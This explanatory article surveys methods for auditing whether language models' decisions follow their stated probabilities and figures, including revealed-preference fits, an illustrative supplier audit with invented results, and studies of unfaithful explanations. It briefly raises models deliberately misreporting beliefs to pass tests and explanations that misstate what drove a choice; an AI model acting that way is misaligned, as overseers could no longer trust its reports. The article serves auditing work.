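The researchers applied the tests to DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, using cases of heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. All 16 combinations of model and condition failed the sufficiency test, but most of the failures were small. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek, and by 15% for Llama. Nine combinations clearly passed the direction test, and only one, Llama on fever,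 clearly failed it.

Some sufficiency failures may have a harmless cause. For example, a model would fail slightly if it rounded 27% and 33% to 30% when reporting a risk but not when deciding. As Yamin and colleagues point out, a model that passes behaves like some reasonable decision-maker who believes the stated probability. But the model may not actually use that probability, and a sufficiently capable model could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

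### Working out the costs from the choices

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, May 2026) used the same models and conditions to estimate the preferences implied by the models' choices, which economists call revealed preferences. If a model diagnoses an illness whenever its stated probability is above 0.2, it acts as though a missed case were four times as bad as a false alarm, because 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. The researchers fitted penalties for a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral to each model's choices, allowing for some randomness. They also asked the models what penalties they would use.

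The table shows how often a model's decision was the best one, given its stated probability and each set of costs. In the last column, the prompt for the decision included the model's own probability, and the researchers fitted the costs again:

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from choices | Inferred costs, own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
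| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

The inferred costs described every model's decisions better, though only slightly for Llama. But the researchers had fitted them to those same decisions, which gave them an advantage. In some conditions, the models also deferred almost every time. A deferral cost near zero then matches nearly all the choices, even if the model ignores its probabilities. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of consistency than it looks.

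The reported costs fit poorly, which is consistent with an earlier finding. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' predictions of their own behaviour were nearly as accurate for other models. A firm that asks a system how it weighs false alarms may therefore get a description of how AI systems generally behave, not of how that system does.

Predicting what happens when the prompt changes is a harder test of the inferred costs. When Yamin and colleagues told the models which costs to use, the method predicted the improvements moderately well, with a correlation of 0.56. When they instead supplied the true probability of illness, the correlation was −0.26, and the models also became more willing to diagnose rather than defer. Supplying a number can therefore change a system's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the number's value, so a test of whether the value matters should include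 a number in every version of the prompt.

The inferred costs also describe only what a model's choices imply. They don't show whether a hospital would accept those costs or how the model reached its decisions.

### Measuring how closely choices track expected utility

A system that usually takes the better option should score higher than one that chooses at random. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, measures this tendency with a number called α, which works like the decisiveness number that Ge and colleagues fitted to choices between gambles. The chance of choosing an option is proportional to e^(α × expected utility). Suppose two options have expected utilities of 0.6 and 0.5, on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. A system with an α of 10 chooses the better option 73% of the time, and one with an α of 50 does so over 99% of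 the time.

Helzner tried the method on two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models chose which insurance claims to investigate and which of several gambles to take, at five settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. GPT-4o's α fell as temperature rose, from about 110 to 52 on the gambles. Helzner found no clear trend for Claude. Temperature may still have affected Claude, because on the insurance claims the experiment could reliably detect only a trend about 12 times as steep as the one it estimated.

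The fall in GPT-4o's α mainly suggests that the measure works, since more randomness should make choices less consistent. A high α doesn't mean that the choices are good. The method estimates the system's beliefs and values from the same choices, so a consistent mistake can look like an unusual belief. In Helzner's example, someone who avoids gambles with unknown odds could get a high score as a pessimist. By the same reasoning, a system that consistently favours well-written proposals could get a high score as one that believes they succeed more often.

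### An audit with three arms

None of these methods changes a calculated figure to see whether the choice changes with it, but a firm can run this test on its own system. The following audit illustrates the test with invented results.

The system must choose between suppliers A and B, with instructions to maximise expected value. The audit has three arms:

| Arm | What changes | What the system should do |
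|---|---|---|
| Figure | B's calculated value is 1,050 in one version and 850 in the other, while A's stays at 950 | Switch from B to A |
| Wording | The case for the worse supplier is plain in one version and persuasive in the other | Make the same choice both times |
| Fault | The prompt gives B's value as 0.60 × 2,000 = 700 | Notice that the answer is 1,200 and choose B |

The figure arm has 200 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair describe the suppliers identically but give different values for B. A program has calculated B's value from order records that the system cannot see, so either value could be correct. If the prompt also showed the probability and the payoff, one of the two values would be visibly wrong, and the system would be right to ignore it.

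The wording arm has another 200 pairs, in which the writing improves but the evidence and figures stay the same. Before the audit, a group of readers should rate both versions with the figures removed, to confirm that the improved version is more convincing.

Suppose the choice switches in 170 of 200 figure pairs (85%), always in the right direction, and in 30 of 200 wording pairs (15%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 63 to 77 percentage points. Because only the figure changed within each figure pair, it must have caused most of those switches. Random variation between runs could explain some of them, but probably in at most about 15% of pairs, the switch rate for the wording pairs.

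Both rates depend on the size of the change, so they don't show that the figure decides 85% of the system's choices and wording the other 15%. Moving B's value from 960 to 940 might produce fewer switches, and a better writer's rewording might produce more.

In the 30 figure pairs without a switch, the system chose the same supplier both times, so one choice in each pair was wrong. These 30 wrong choices out of 400 each gave up 100, for an average loss of 7.5 per decision. A system that ignored the figure and always chose A would lose an average of 50 per decision.

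If 28 of the 30 switches in the wording arm were towards the supplier with the more persuasive case, persuasion is the likely cause. If the switches were split evenly, the system was probably just inconsistent, and running identical prompts twice would show how often that happens. The other 170 pairs may also contain wrong choices, since a system that always chooses A never switches, so the auditor must also check each choice against the figures.

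The fault arm shows whether the system follows figures too readily. If it accepts the faulty value and chooses A in 160 of 200 cases, the 170 switches in the figure arm are less reassuring, because the system seems to follow whatever number it gets. If it chooses A in only 10, it can follow a figure it has no reason to doubt and still correct one that is plainly wrong. The faults should favour A in half the cases and B in the other half, so that a system with a fixed preference cannot pass. The auditor should also run each case with the correct calculation, to check that the fault caused the wrong choice.

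*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on 12 open models. The models filled in a structure, such as a marking checklist, and then gave a decision that was supposed to follow from it by a fixed rule. The researchers edited the structure, left the original question in place and asked for the decision again. On three of the four tasks, the decision matched the structure before the edit but not after it in 18 to 23% of cases.

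Their experiment also shows why the fault arm should be separate. One task was to trace a short computer program step by step and give its output. The largest Qwen3 model's answers matched its own trace 74% of the time, but matched the edited trace only 17% of the time. The model had probably worked out the output directly from the program, which was still visible. Many of the edits put an error into a correct trace, so the model often had to ignore them to get the right output. Somov and colleagues still counted this as a failure to follow the trace. More worryingly, models were generally more likely to follow an edit that introduced an error than one that corrected an error.

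The gap fell below 3 percentage points for most combinations of model and task when the models passed the structure to a program that worked out the decision. A firm whose decision depends only on comparing two figures can avoid the problem by having a program make the comparison.

### When the explanation cites the figure

Counting how many of the system's explanations cite the calculated value doesn't show whether its choices depend on that value. For example, a system might choose B both times in a figure pair. With B's value at 1,050, it writes that B has the higher expected value. With B's value at 850, it writes that B is only slightly behind and has better references. The first explanation is accurate and cites the right figure, but it doesn't reveal that the system would also choose B at the lower value.

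Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, found a similar mismatch in real models. Four small or medium-sized models, including GPT-5-mini, chose between options such as two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, durability and how reliably patients would take them. A formula fitted to each model's choices predicted 80.4% of its choices on new problems, but the quality a model named as most important had the most weight in its formula only 61% of the time. The weights are estimates, and two qualities sometimes matter almost equally, so a mismatch doesn't always mean the model's explanation was false.

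A model may also settle on an action well before its reasoning states one. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* tested this by interrupting gpt-oss-20b at many points in its reasoning and making it choose immediately. The model's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the text clearly stated the decision, the preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens (several hundred words). The earlier reasoning may still have influenced the choice, but the sentence stating the decision often came too late to do so.

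If the system calculates the figure itself, an auditor can replace the figure in its written working and let it continue. This test may overstate how much the system normally relies on its working. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave Qwen3-4B puzzles that required looking up a chain of facts. When they edited the text of one step, the final answer changed as predicted in 88.2% of cases. When they instead replaced the model's internal activations at that step, leaving the text alone, the answer changed as predicted in 76.9%. Some of this difference probably comes from the limits of replacing activations, because doing so for the original fact in the prompt should always change the answer but worked only 83% of the time.
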